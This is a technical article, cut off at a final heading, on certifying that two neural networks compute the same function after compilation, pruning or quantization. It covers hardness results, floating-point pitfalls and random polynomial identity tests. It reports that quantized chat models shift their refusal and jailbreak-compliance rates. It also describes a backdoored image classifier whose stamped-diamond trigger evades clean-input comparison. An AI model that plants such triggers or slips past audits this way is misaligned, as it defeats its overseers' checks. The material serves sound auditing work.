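# Certifying that two neural networks compute the same function: random tests, algebraic methods and hardness results

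## What it means for two networks to be equal, and how that can be proved

Equivalence checking for neural networks is the problem of deciding whether two networks compute the same function, meaning that they give the same output on every input. The question usually comes up after an audit, when the network that reaches users differs from the one a safety team examined. A compiler may have rewritten the network for particular hardware, or engineers may have pruned it (deleted units or weights that seemed to contribute little), quantized it (stored each weight in fewer bits) or retrained it on new data. If the deployed network computes the same function as the audited one, every finding about the audited network's outputs also holds for the deployed one, without new experiments. Findings about its internals, such as what a particular hidden unit responds to, may not carry over, because two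 networks can compute the same function in different ways. If the functions differ, each finding must be justified separately for the deployed network.

Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that the chat model running on a phone or laptop is rarely the one that evaluators tested, because it usually stores each weight in only 4 bits. Kaya compared three small chat models with their quantized copies on harmful requests, with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already filled in. The 8-bit copies assigned almost the same likelihood to reference text as the originals, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals' token for token. The rate of harmful replies did not change measurably at 8 bits. At 4 bits it sometimes changed, and not always in the same direction. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B went on to harmful content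 in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original, according to an automated judge. On a separate set of jailbreak prompts with no forced opening, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, against 45.0% for the original.

General quality scores do not catch such changes. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format and found nine in which quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Regulators do not require equality. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code for providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, waives independent external evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario, obtain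 scores on light-weight benchmarks no higher than the reference model's, and know of no difference likely to raise the risk materially. Providers also need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that remain appropriate, according to the text that the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. A copy whose refusals had collapsed could meet the benchmark condition if the benchmarks measured only capability, but it would fail the condition about known differences if somebody had measured its refusals.

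### Different weights, same function

A feed-forward network is a circuit that applies a fixed sequence of simple operations to its inputs. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, the hidden units apply ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The network's function is then linear on each activation region, meaning a set of inputs on which the same units are active. With an activation such as z², the network uses only additions and multiplications, so it is an arithmetic circuit and its output is a polynomial in the inputs.

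Here are two ReLU networks with one input and two hidden units:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(x + 2)

g(x) = ReLU(3x + 6) + 8·ReLU(0.25x − 0.25)

The functions f and g are equal, although no weight of f is in the same position in g. At x = 3, for instance, both give 19. The two hidden units have been swapped and rescaled. Since ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any c > 0, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) state both operations for hidden layers at any depth, and call the set of all weights that give one function a fiber. Fibers are large because even a single layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ orderings, before any rescaling. Finding differences between the weights in two files can therefore prove very little.

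Two networks can be equal without being related in this way. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) gives a three-unit network that computes the larger of two numbers, shown in the first line below. Swapping the inputs gives the second line.

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁)

The second network has a hidden unit that depends only on x₁ and the first has none, so reordering and rescaling hidden units cannot turn one network into the other. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe other cases where different networks compute the same function, which arise only when one hidden layer feeds another.

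### Exact, approximate and top-1 equivalence

Three notions of equality are in use, and each refers to a stated domain, the set of inputs over which the claim ranges.

- Two networks are exactly equivalent if they give the same output on every input in the domain.
- They are ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by at most ε on every input in the domain. For networks with several outputs, the bound here applies to each output separately.
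- Two classifiers are top-1 equivalent if they choose the same class on every input in the domain. A fixed rule, such as taking the lowest-numbered class, settles ties.

*On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2022) calls the first "strict equivalence" and the last "argmax equivalence". *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues, 2021) uses the second and third to compare an original network with a compressed one.

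How much the domain matters shows in a second network from Bollig's notes. It has the same shape as the maximum network, but its weights look like the product of training:

h(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

Since h(3, 2) = 3.049 and h(4, 9) = 9.026, h looks like a slightly inaccurate maximum. We can check whether h and the maximum are 0.1-equivalent on the domain where both inputs lie between 1 and 10. The first two units are always active there, so only two linear pieces remain. Where x₂ is larger, h minus the maximum is 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂. Where x₁ is larger, it is 0.07 − 0.0057x₁ − 0.0019x₂. Both expressions stay between −0.006 and 0.063, which proves 0.1-equivalence.

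If the inputs can go down to 0, the second unit switches off in a thin wedge where x₂ is less than about 0.088x₁. At (10, 0), h outputs 10.853, an error of 0.853. The error exceeds 0.1 on only about 3.8% of the larger square, so ten random test points would all miss that region about two times in three.

Exact equivalence of ReLU networks also depends on the domain, because ReLU(x) and x agree for every x ≥ 0 but for no negative x. If two polynomials agree exactly on a box, however small, they agree everywhere. This does not hold for agreement within a tolerance. For example, the polynomials x and 1.01x are within 0.01 of each other between −1 and 1 but differ by 10 at x = 1000.

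Neither of the two weaker notions implies the other. Outputs (0.50, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.50) differ by only 0.01 in each coordinate but put different classes first, while (0.51, 0.49) and (100, 0) put the same class first but are far apart. If the winning class of f leads every other class by more than 2ε at some input, an ε-equivalent network picks the same class there, because the winner's score can fall by at most ε and a rival's can rise by at most ε. In text generation, the lead is often smaller than that. When a model always emits its top-scoring token, resolving one near-tie differently can change all the text after it. Kaya attributes the changed safety labels of the 8-bit copies to this mechanism.

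Another weakness of approximate equivalence is that it is not transitive, which matters when a model goes through several releases. Suppose the audited network computes x, a pruned version computes x + 0.08, and a quantized copy of the pruned version computes x + 0.16. With ε = 0.1, each version is ε-equivalent to the one before, but the last is not ε-equivalent to the first because they differ by 0.16. In general, k steps guarantee only a difference of at most kε. Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that exact and top-1 equivalence are transitive. An auditor who works with a tolerance should therefore compare each release with the audited original or add up the tolerances.

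### Equal in which arithmetic?

All of these definitions assume that the output is a definite number, and that number depends on the arithmetic used. Mathematicians usually treat weights and inputs as real numbers and the operations as exact. The equalities above are over the reals.

Algebraic checks often replace the real numbers with a finite field, a system of finitely many numbers that allows addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The standard example is arithmetic modulo a prime p, where computation is exact and numbers stay below p. If two networks with integer weights and polynomial activations are equal over the reals, they are also equal modulo p, so a difference modulo p proves a difference over the reals. However, networks that differ over the reals can still agree modulo p. Their difference may have only coefficients divisible by p, as 7x does modulo 7, or it may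 be a nonzero polynomial that is zero at every element of the field, as x³ − x is modulo 3. Choosing a large prime guards against both problems. The method does not carry over to ReLU networks, because max(0, z) requires an ordering of the numbers, and the numbers modulo p have no ordering that respects addition.

Deployed networks use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give two examples of the effect. In the first, which uses double precision and rounds down, evaluating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. In the second, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double. If three hidden units contribute 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ to an output, then reordering the units, which is harmless over the reals, can change the result from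 0 to 1. Rescaling is safe when c is a power of two, barring overflow and underflow, but not when c = 3, since 3 × 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004 in double precision.

Szász and colleagues distinguish the theoretical network, a function on real numbers, from the deployed one, which also depends on the number format, the hardware and the order of operations. On parallel hardware that order can vary from run to run, in which case they treat the output as a set of possible values. The same weights can therefore compute different functions on two machines. Equality over the real numbers does not guarantee equality in deployment, nor does it follow when two deployed networks agree on every representable input. A certificate of equality must specify the arithmetic it applies to as well as the domain.

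### The difference network, and the asymmetry of proof

Comparing two networks f and g can be reduced to checking a single network, called the difference network. It runs f and g side by side on the same input and subtracts their outputs, so it computes d(x) = f(x) − g(x). The two networks are equal on a domain exactly when d is zero everywhere on it. The difference network is roughly as large as f and g combined. If one of them has fewer layers, extra ReLU units can carry its values forward unchanged, because z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z). For ε-equivalence, every output of d must stay between −ε and ε. Checking top-1 equivalence requires the outputs of f and g themselves, because their difference alone does not show which class has the highest score.

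For the two maximum networks, the identity just used settles the matter by hand. The difference of their first units is x₁ − x₂, the remaining units of the first network add up to x₂, those of the second add up to x₁, and

d(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ − x₁ = 0.

So a network with six working hidden units can be zero everywhere.

One input is enough to prove that two networks differ. For example, running both networks on (10, 0) shows that h is not the maximum. Equality is a claim about all inputs, and on a large domain no number of passed tests proves it in the same way. *Property Testing of Computational Networks* (2025) gives the extreme case, the OR function, which differs from the constant 1 on a single Boolean input. Let s be the sum of 30 input variables, each 0 or 1. The network ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1) outputs 1 unless every variable is 0. It agrees with the constant 1 on all but one of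 the 1,073,741,824 possible inputs, and a million random tests would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding the exception.

Complexity theory describes this asymmetry with the classes P, NP and coNP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a polynomial-time algorithm can check, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers have such proofs. Every problem in P is also in NP and coNP. The question "are these two ReLU networks equal?" is in coNP, and the proof of a "no" answer is an input where the networks differ.

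An input whose coordinates have endlessly many digits cannot serve as a short proof that two networks differ. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes the standard remedy, in which the proof lists the active units. Both networks are linear within that activation region, so a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints, solvable in polynomial time) finds a suitable input with a short description. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) restricts inputs to points with short descriptions, so a single input at which the network exceeds a threshold serves as the proof of "no", even for networks three units wide.

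Some equal pairs have short proofs of equality. For f and g at the start, the ordering of the units and the two scale factors are such a proof. No known kind of short proof works for every equal pair. For ReLU networks, deciding equivalence is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in coNP. Wurm gives a two-line argument for exact equivalence, Teuber and colleagues prove it for ε-equivalence, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) proves it for top-1 equivalence. So no polynomial-time algorithm decides every case unless P = NP, and short proofs for all equal pairs would imply NP = coNP. Exact solvers still work on many small instances. They search for an input that violates equivalence, and either return one or prove that none exists.

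### What a check can see and what its verdict is worth

A white-box check reads the weights, while a black-box check only submits inputs and sees outputs, as a customer does through an API. A black-box tester can still evaluate d at any chosen point by querying both networks and subtracting, but cannot look for activation regions that no query has reached.

That restriction is severe when nothing else is known about the networks. Take any two neighbouring test points on a line and an interval from a to a + 2δ that fits between them. The expression

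(K/δ)·[ReLU(x − a) − 2·ReLU(x − a − δ) + ReLU(x − a − 2δ)]

is zero outside that interval and rises to K at its midpoint. Three extra hidden units therefore suffice to hide a difference of any height K from any finite set of tests fixed in advance. A polynomial of known degree leaves no such room. A nonzero polynomial of degree 4 in one variable has at most four zeros, so five distinct points always expose it, and tests at random points extend this idea to many variables.

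A test is complete if it accepts all equal pairs, and sound if it rejects unequal pairs with high probability. (The "complete" in "coNP-complete" is unrelated.) A random test that rejects only after finding an input where the outputs differ has one-sided error. In exact arithmetic, it can wrongly accept a pair but never wrongly reject one. If one run accepts an unequal pair with probability at most 1/4, ten independent runs all accept it with probability at most 1/4¹⁰, about one in a million. This probability is over the test's random choices, for a fixed unequal pair. It is not the probability that the two networks are equal, which would also depend on how likely a difference was beforehand.

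Researchers who build verifiers define "sound" and "complete" without the probability. Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever it returns "true", and complete if it returns "true" whenever the property holds. It may also return "unknown". A search for counterexamples that returns "true" after finding none, as an ordinary test suite does, is therefore complete but not sound, provided that it runs the deployed implementation. Rounding can also make a test incomplete. A test that requires identical floating-point outputs will reject some pairs that are equal over the reals, as the reordered sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ shows.

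### A rule for all weights, or a fact about given weights

People who say that a transformation "preserves the function" may mean either of two things. One is that a rewriting is valid for all weights. Two successive layers with no activation between them, for example, can always merge into one:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

This holds for any matrices W₁ and W₂ and any biases b₁ and b₂, so one proof covers every network to which a compiler applies the rule. The other claim concerns two given sets of weights, and only the inputs vary. For example, if the domain is 0 ≤ x ≤ 4, the unit ReLU(x − 5) is never active, so deleting it does not change the network's output. The same deletion would not be valid for every domain and every bias.

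A valid rule implies that the two networks are equal for every choice of weights. If the rule fails, a given pair may still be equal for its particular weights. Treating the weights as variables also changes the algebra, because the unknowns then multiply one another. For example, the product W₂W₁x has degree 1 in x when the weights are fixed, but degree 3 when the weights are variables too.

Letting the weights vary can make a question about networks much harder. Wurm shows this for a related question, whether some weights within stated ranges, together with some input, can produce an unsafe output. This is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks whose units apply no activation function. When the weights are fixed, the usual verification questions about such networks have polynomial-time algorithms. Rewriting rules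 that involve only additions and multiplications can still be tested at random points, because each is a polynomial identity in the weights and inputs together.

A proof of a compiler's rule covers only the rule as written, so a programming error in the compiler can still produce a network that breaks it. Comparing a network before and after compilation catches such an error, but doesn't show that the next network will be compiled correctly. Quantization and retraining have no general rule to prove, because rounding or further training changes the function for almost any weights. The same is true of pruning, unless the deleted parts never affect the output. In these cases an auditor can only compare two given networks, nearly always testing for equality within a tolerance or top-1 equivalence instead of exact equality.

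## Testing networks with polynomial activations at random points

If two networks use only additions and multiplications, an auditor can use a few forward passes to test whether they are exactly equivalent. The difference between their outputs is a polynomial in the inputs, and a nonzero polynomial of known degree is zero at only a small share of the points in a large grid. If the networks compute different functions, their outputs will therefore very likely differ at a single random grid point. This is a case of polynomial identity testing (PIT), the task of deciding whether an arithmetic circuit computes the zero polynomial.

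Multiplying out both polynomials and comparing their coefficients would also determine, without randomness, whether the networks compute the same function, but the number of coefficients grows too fast. Three squaring layers on 100 inputs can produce a polynomial of degree 8 with up to about 350 billion coefficients.

### The procedure

From here on, d stands for a degree and f − g for the difference network.

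1. Form the difference network f − g.
2. Bound its degree d. The degree of a polynomial is the largest sum of exponents in any one term, so xy² has degree 3. The architecture gives an upper bound without any look at the weights.
3. Choose a field. Draw a prime p at random from a range far above d, and compute with the integers modulo p.
4. Draw a random point, picking each input coordinate independently and uniformly from 0, 1, …, p − 1.
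5. Evaluate f and g at that point, reducing modulo p after every operation.
6. Reject if any output differs. If all outputs agree, accept, or go back to step 4 to lower the chance of error.

Trained weights are rarely integers, but they have exact counterparts in the field. A floating-point weight is an integer multiplied or divided by a power of two, and we can divide by two modulo any odd prime. Modulo 101, for example, dividing by 4 is the same as multiplying by 76, because 4 × 76 = 304 = 3 × 101 + 1.

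The test has one-sided error, so only an acceptance can be wrong. If two unequal networks still differ modulo p, they agree at a random point with probability at most d/p. If each network has 10 squaring layers, then d ≤ 2¹⁰ = 1024. With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, a prime that fits in a 64-bit machine word, the error probability is at most about 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ per point. Testing two independent points reduces this bound to about 2 × 10⁻³¹.

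An auditor cannot run this test with only a public API. Theorists call the test black-box because it only evaluates the networks, but it evaluates them modulo p, and the degree bound holds only if the networks have the stated architecture. In practice, the auditor needs the weights or has to trust the developer to run the networks in modular arithmetic.

### A small case by hand

One network has two hidden units, which square x + y and x − y, and it adds the results to get (x + y)² + (x − y)². A second network squares x and y and doubles each square, which gives 2x² + 2y². Expanding the brackets shows that the two are equal, so their outputs modulo 101 agree at every point. At (3, 5), for example, both output 68.

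No reordering or rescaling of hidden units turns one of these networks into the other, because no multiple of x + y equals x or y. *Exceptional Singularities in Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) gives similar examples for deeper networks. It considers fully connected architectures with two consecutive squaring layers, hidden layers of equal width (at least two units) and an input layer at least as wide. For each architecture, it constructs three sets of weights that compute the same function but are not related by reordering and rescaling. A check that compared weights up to reordering and rescaling would wrongly reject such pairs, whereas a check that evaluates the networks accepts them.

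Changing the output weights of the first network from 1 and 1 to 1.25 and 0.75 makes it compute 2x² + 2y² + xy. Modulo 101 the new weights are 77 and 26, so the output at (3, 5) is 77 × 64 + 26 × 4 = 5032, which is 83 modulo 101. The second network gave 68, so the test rejects the pair. At (0, 7) both networks output 98, so a test at that point alone would have missed the difference.

The second network minus the altered one is −xy, which is zero modulo 101 only when x = 0 or y = 0. Each condition holds at 101 points, and (0, 0) satisfies both, so the two networks agree at 201 of the 10,201 points. The general bound for degree 2 is 2/101 of the points, or 202, one more than the exact count. Even in this small field, the probability that ten independent random points all fail to reveal the difference is below 10⁻¹⁷.

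### Why a random point is enough

The bound d/p comes from the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. Let q be a nonzero polynomial of degree d in n variables over a field, and let S be a finite set of field elements. If r₁, …, rₙ are independent uniform draws from S, then q(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0 with probability at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of elements of S. In the procedure above, S is the whole field, so |S| = p.

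*Verifying Identities, and Some Complexity* (Har-Peled, 2024) gives the full proof, which is by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, q has at most d zeros, because each zero r lets us divide q by x − r, which lowers the degree by one. So at most d of the |S| possible draws are zeros.

With more variables, suppose that the lemma holds for n − 1 of them, and sort the terms of q by powers of x₁:

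q = q₀ + x₁q₁ + x₁²q₂ + … + x₁ᵏqₖ

Here each coefficient qᵢ involves only x₂, …, xₙ, and k is the highest power whose coefficient is not the zero polynomial. Since x₁ᵏqₖ has degree at most d, qₖ has degree at most d − k. Draw r₂, …, rₙ first. By the induction assumption, qₖ is zero there with probability at most (d − k)/|S|. If qₖ is not zero there, q has become a polynomial of degree exactly k in x₁ alone, and the independent draw r₁ is one of its zeros with probability at most k/|S|. So q(r₁, …, rₙ) = 0 has probability at most

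(d − k)/|S| + k/|S| = d/|S|.

For −xy, the coefficient of x is −y. The two terms of the bound cover draws with y = 0 and draws with x = 0 but y ≠ 0.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs, the width of the layers or the size of the weights. However, the one-variable step requires a field. Modulo 8, which is not prime, x² − 1 has degree 2 but four zeros (1, 3, 5 and 7). The step also requires polynomials. *Lossless Compression of Structured Convolutional Models via Lifting* (2020) notes that the argument fails for ReLU networks, which can be zero at infinitely many points of a line.

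For comparing polynomial networks, a random point modulo p is a better test than a photograph or a sentence, even when the networks are meant for such inputs. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a small classifier of house-number images by stamping a black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images "9". The trained model put 96% of stamped images in class 9 while its accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%, and comparing outputs on clean images barely distinguished it from the version before the attack. The classifier has a single layer of degree 2, so if two of its versions differ at all, a test at one random point modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 misses the difference with probability at most about 10⁻¹⁸, and the tester doesn't need to know about the diamond.

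The random test would also reject two versions of a network separated by one harmless training step. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead propose a graded similarity score, which they compute from the weights. The score is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other, so a network and a copy with doubled outputs score 1. The random test correctly rejects that pair, since the two functions differ.

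### Which networks qualify

Two rules bound the degree. The degree of a sum is at most the largest degree among its terms, and the degree of a product is the sum of its factors' degrees. Weights and biases are constants, so they have degree 0. The table applies these rules to common components.

| Component | Degree of the output, if the input has degree k |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, convolution, average pooling | k |
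| BatchNorm with stored averages | k |
| Squaring activation | 2k |
| Polynomial activation of degree r | rk |
| Bilinear layer (product of two linear maps) | 2k |
| Bilinear attention | 5k |
| Fourth-power attention with a constant normalizer | 9k |
| Residual connection | the larger of the two degrees it adds |

A bilinear layer computes two linear maps of its input, multiplies them entry by entry and applies a third linear map. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a gated linear unit without the elementwise nonlinearity and reports competitive performance. Attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different positions, normally passes products of "queries" and "keys" through softmax, which uses exponentials and therefore requires other methods. Bilinear attention instead multiplies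 two such patterns of products. Each pattern has degree 2 in the input and the "values" they weight have degree 1, so the output has degree 5.

The largest networks known to qualify are image classifiers. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) replaces the activations of standard vision models with entry-by-entry products. Its main models still contain two steps that are not polynomial. LayerNorm divides by a square root computed from the input, and attention raises the query–key products to the fourth power and then divides by a sum that depends on the input. A further variant replaces LayerNorm with a BatchNorm that uses stored averages when the model runs, and divides by a stored estimate of the attention sum, which gives the degree of 9 in the table. This variant uses only additions and multiplications. It has 26 million parameters and classifies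 82.7% of ImageNet test images correctly, compared with 83.9% with LayerNorm and 82.1% for ConvNeXt-T, a conventional network of similar size.

Wang and colleagues also apply a sigmoid to certain scaling factors when training these models. This doesn't stop the network from being a polynomial in its input, because the sigmoid acts only on trained parameters, and after training one can fold its value into the neighbouring weights.

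Networks built for encrypted inputs are also candidates for the random test. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server evaluate an arithmetic circuit on data it cannot read, but comparisons take a lot of computation. Developers therefore often replace ReLU with a square or another low-degree polynomial, according to *Decision-Aware Quadratic ReLU Replacement for HE-Friendly Inference* (2026). The random test can compare two versions of such a network. It can't show that the polynomial network equals the ReLU network it replaced, and in general the two are not equal.

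Today's chat models as a whole are not polynomial networks, so this test applies only to parts of them. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes that gated layers with a nonlinearity remain the default in deployed language models, and that a bilinear version requires training from scratch. *Identity Testing for Circuits with Exponentiation Gates* (2025) describes how optimizing compilers already use random identity tests to find redundant computation in the stretches of a network between nonlinear activations. The compilers evaluate a stretch rather than read its weights because the network is already on a GPU or similar device, where evaluation takes much less compute.

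### Degree doubles with every layer

A squaring layer doubles the degree of its input. Starting from x, successive layers can give x², x⁴ and x⁸, so L squaring layers give degree up to 2ᴸ. Testing deep networks would be impractical if the number of test points had to grow with the degree. Rubinfeld and Prior (2026), in *Polynomial Identity Testing*, point out that checking d + 1 distinct points is enough to determine with certainty whether two one-variable polynomials of degree at most d are equal. With 200 squaring layers, this would take about 10⁶⁰ evaluations.

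The random test needs only a larger prime. To keep the error d/p below 2⁻⁵⁰ when d = 2ᴸ, p must exceed 2ᴸ⁺⁵⁰, so it has about L + 50 bits, and each extra layer adds one bit. The deepest models of Wang and colleagues have just under 200 layers. For a network with 200 layers of degree 2, the prime has 251 bits and every intermediate value fits in four 64-bit words.

Language models with bilinear layers have even lower degrees. A block with one bilinear attention layer and one bilinear layer multiplies the degree by 5 × 2 = 10, so 12 blocks on an input of fixed length have degree at most 10¹². With p = 2⁶¹ − 1, testing at one random point has an error probability of at most 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, and testing at three reduces this to below 10⁻¹⁹.

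This is why PIT is considered easy for randomized algorithms even though some small circuits compute polynomials of very high degree. *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory* (2024) places PIT for integer circuits in coRP, the class of problems with a fast randomized test that accepts every "yes" case and usually rejects a "no" case. Without randomness, the best known algorithms for general circuits take exponential time, according to *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026).

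### Linear networks and Freivalds' check

A network with no activations computes a polynomial of degree 1 at any depth. For such networks, the random test dates back to 1977, when Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without computing it. If a compiler has merged two linear layers W₁ and W₂ into a single matrix C, the test checks that C = W₂W₁ by drawing a random vector r and comparing Cr with W₂(W₁r).

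For example, let W₁ have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let W₂ have rows (0, 1) and (1, 1). The correct product W₂W₁ has rows (3, 4) and (4, 6), but the compiler's matrix C has 7 in place of the 6. For r = (5, 9), W₁r = (23, 51) and W₂(W₁r) = (51, 74), whereas Cr = (51, 83), so the check rejects C. It would have accepted C only if the second entry of r had been 0, which has probability 1/101 when the entries are drawn modulo 101.

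The same reasoning covers every wrong product. If C − W₂W₁ is not zero, it has a nonzero row, and that row times r is a nonzero polynomial of degree 1 in the entries of r, so the test misses the error with probability at most 1/p. Har-Peled's version works with single bits modulo 2, where each round misses with probability up to 1/2. One round modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 has about the same error bound as 61 such rounds. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives a variant that draws only one random number s and sets r = (s, s², …, sⁿ). This uses fewer random numbers, but the row times r is now a polynomial of degree up to n in s, which raises the error bound to n/p.

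For n × n matrices, schoolbook multiplication takes n³ multiplications and the check takes 3n². At n = 4096, that is 69 billion against 50 million. Faster ways to multiply matrices exist, but Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that every arithmetic circuit for the task needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This exceeds 3n² for n above 1296, so above that size no method of recomputing the product can use fewer multiplications than the check.

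*Maverick* (2026), which uses Freivalds' check for private language-model inference, notes that checking the product of one matrix and one vector takes as much computation as the multiplication itself. The auditor also needs the matrices. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a developer who keeps the weights secret and publishes only a cryptographic commitment to them (a fingerprint that prevents later changes) has not given the auditor enough to run the check.

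### How the test can fail

**The field is too small.** Like x³ − x modulo 3, the polynomial xᵖ − x is zero everywhere modulo p, so two networks that differ by x¹⁰¹ − x pass the test at every point modulo 101. The auditor can tell in advance, because the bound d/p is then 101/101 = 1, which guarantees nothing. A larger prime fixes this. Chukhin and colleagues note that networks defined over a small field can be evaluated in an extension field, a larger field that contains the small one.

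**Without a modulus, the numbers grow very quickly.** Rao (2024) warns in *Error reduction, Schwartz-Zippel, Polynomial identity testing* that an arithmetic circuit with s operations can produce a number near 2^(2^s). Consider a network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 units in each squaring layer and 8-bit integer weights. Each weighted sum can be 17 bits longer than the layer's inputs, and squaring then doubles the length. Starting from 61-bit inputs, ten layers give numbers of about 97,000 bits, which a computer can still handle. After thirty layers, a single number would fill nearly 13 gigabytes.

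In most software the auditor would notice this because the program would slow down and run out of memory. Ordinary 64-bit integers are riskier because they overflow silently, which amounts to computing modulo 2⁶⁴. The integers modulo 2⁶⁴ are not a field, and the polynomial 2⁶³(x² − x) is zero modulo 2⁶⁴ at every integer x because x² − x is always even.

A test modulo a prime cannot distinguish two networks if the prime divides every coefficient of their difference. For example, the networks 2x² + 2y² and 2x² + 2y² + 101xy differ over the integers but agree modulo 101 at every integer point, so testing more points does not help. Only a test with another prime can reveal the error, which is why the prime is drawn at random.

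The remaining risk depends on the size of the coefficients. In the 1,000-unit network with ten squaring layers, the rule "add 17 bits, then double" keeps every coefficient of the difference below 2³⁴⁸⁰⁰. Such a number has fewer than 580 prime factors above 2⁶⁰, and there are about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ primes between 2⁶⁰ and 2⁶¹. A random prime from that range is therefore bad with probability at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This is larger than the error from the random point, which is below 10⁻¹⁵, so an auditor who repeats the test should draw a new prime as well as a new point each time.

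Using enough different primes removes this risk completely, because they cannot all divide a nonzero coefficient if their product exceeds every possible coefficient. *Parallel Identity Testing for Skew Circuits with Big Powers and Applications* (2015) applies this argument to a related kind of circuit. Here 580 primes above 2⁶⁰ would be enough. Random primes of this size are quick to find, but finding much longer ones can take more time than the rest of the computation. *Random primes without primality testing* (Giorgi, Grenet and colleagues, 2022) shows how to compute modulo a random composite number instead.

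**Floating-point arithmetic can make equal networks look different.** Suppose the auditor evaluates both networks in double precision instead of in the field. At x = 2⁵³ and y = 1, (x + y)² + (x − y)² comes out 2⁵⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶, smaller than 2x² + 2y², although the two expressions are algebraically equal. The computer rounds x + y down to 2⁵³, and squaring magnifies the error. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) warns that a polynomial can change materially when a program rounds its coefficients and intermediate results to the short number formats of AI hardware.

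An auditor who ignores small discrepancies cannot tell a tiny difference from none. For example, if two networks differ only by the term 2⁻⁶⁰xy, their outputs for inputs around 1 will normally be the same, because the difference is far below the spacing of double-precision numbers. The finite field has no small numbers. Modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 we have 2⁶¹ = 1, so 2⁻⁶⁰ = 2 and the difference becomes 2xy, which the test finds as easily as any other difference of degree 2. The test does not show whether a difference of 2⁻⁶⁰ matters in practice, which requires a tolerance and other tools.

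Freivalds' check can also be run in floating point. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested it in single precision on three hardware platforms with ten random vectors, and found that the computation it needs, relative to the multiplication, falls in proportion to 1/n. The check is useful in floating point for finding faulty hardware or software, but the error bound of 1/p assumes exact arithmetic in a field and does not apply.

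**The inputs may be limited to a few values.** An acceptance is still safe, because equal polynomials agree on every domain. A rejection may not matter, because different polynomials can agree on all the allowed inputs, as x² and x do at 0 and 1. Deciding whether a circuit is zero on all binary inputs is as hard as any problem in coNP. Rao presents this problem as an NP-complete variant, but that label usually refers to the opposite question of whether some input gives a nonzero value. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, draws a similar contrast. Deciding whether any input makes a circuit output "true" is NP-complete even for simple circuits of AND and OR gates, while a random point is enough to test whether a polynomial is nonzero.

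When image pixels take integer values from 0 to 255, a nonzero polynomial can be zero on every image. One example is x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 255), where x is the value of one pixel. It has degree 256, which eight squaring layers can reach. If the difference between two networks is a nonzero polynomial of degree below 256, the lemma, with the 256 pixel values as S, gives a miss probability below 1, so the networks must differ on some image.

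### Draw the points after both networks are fixed

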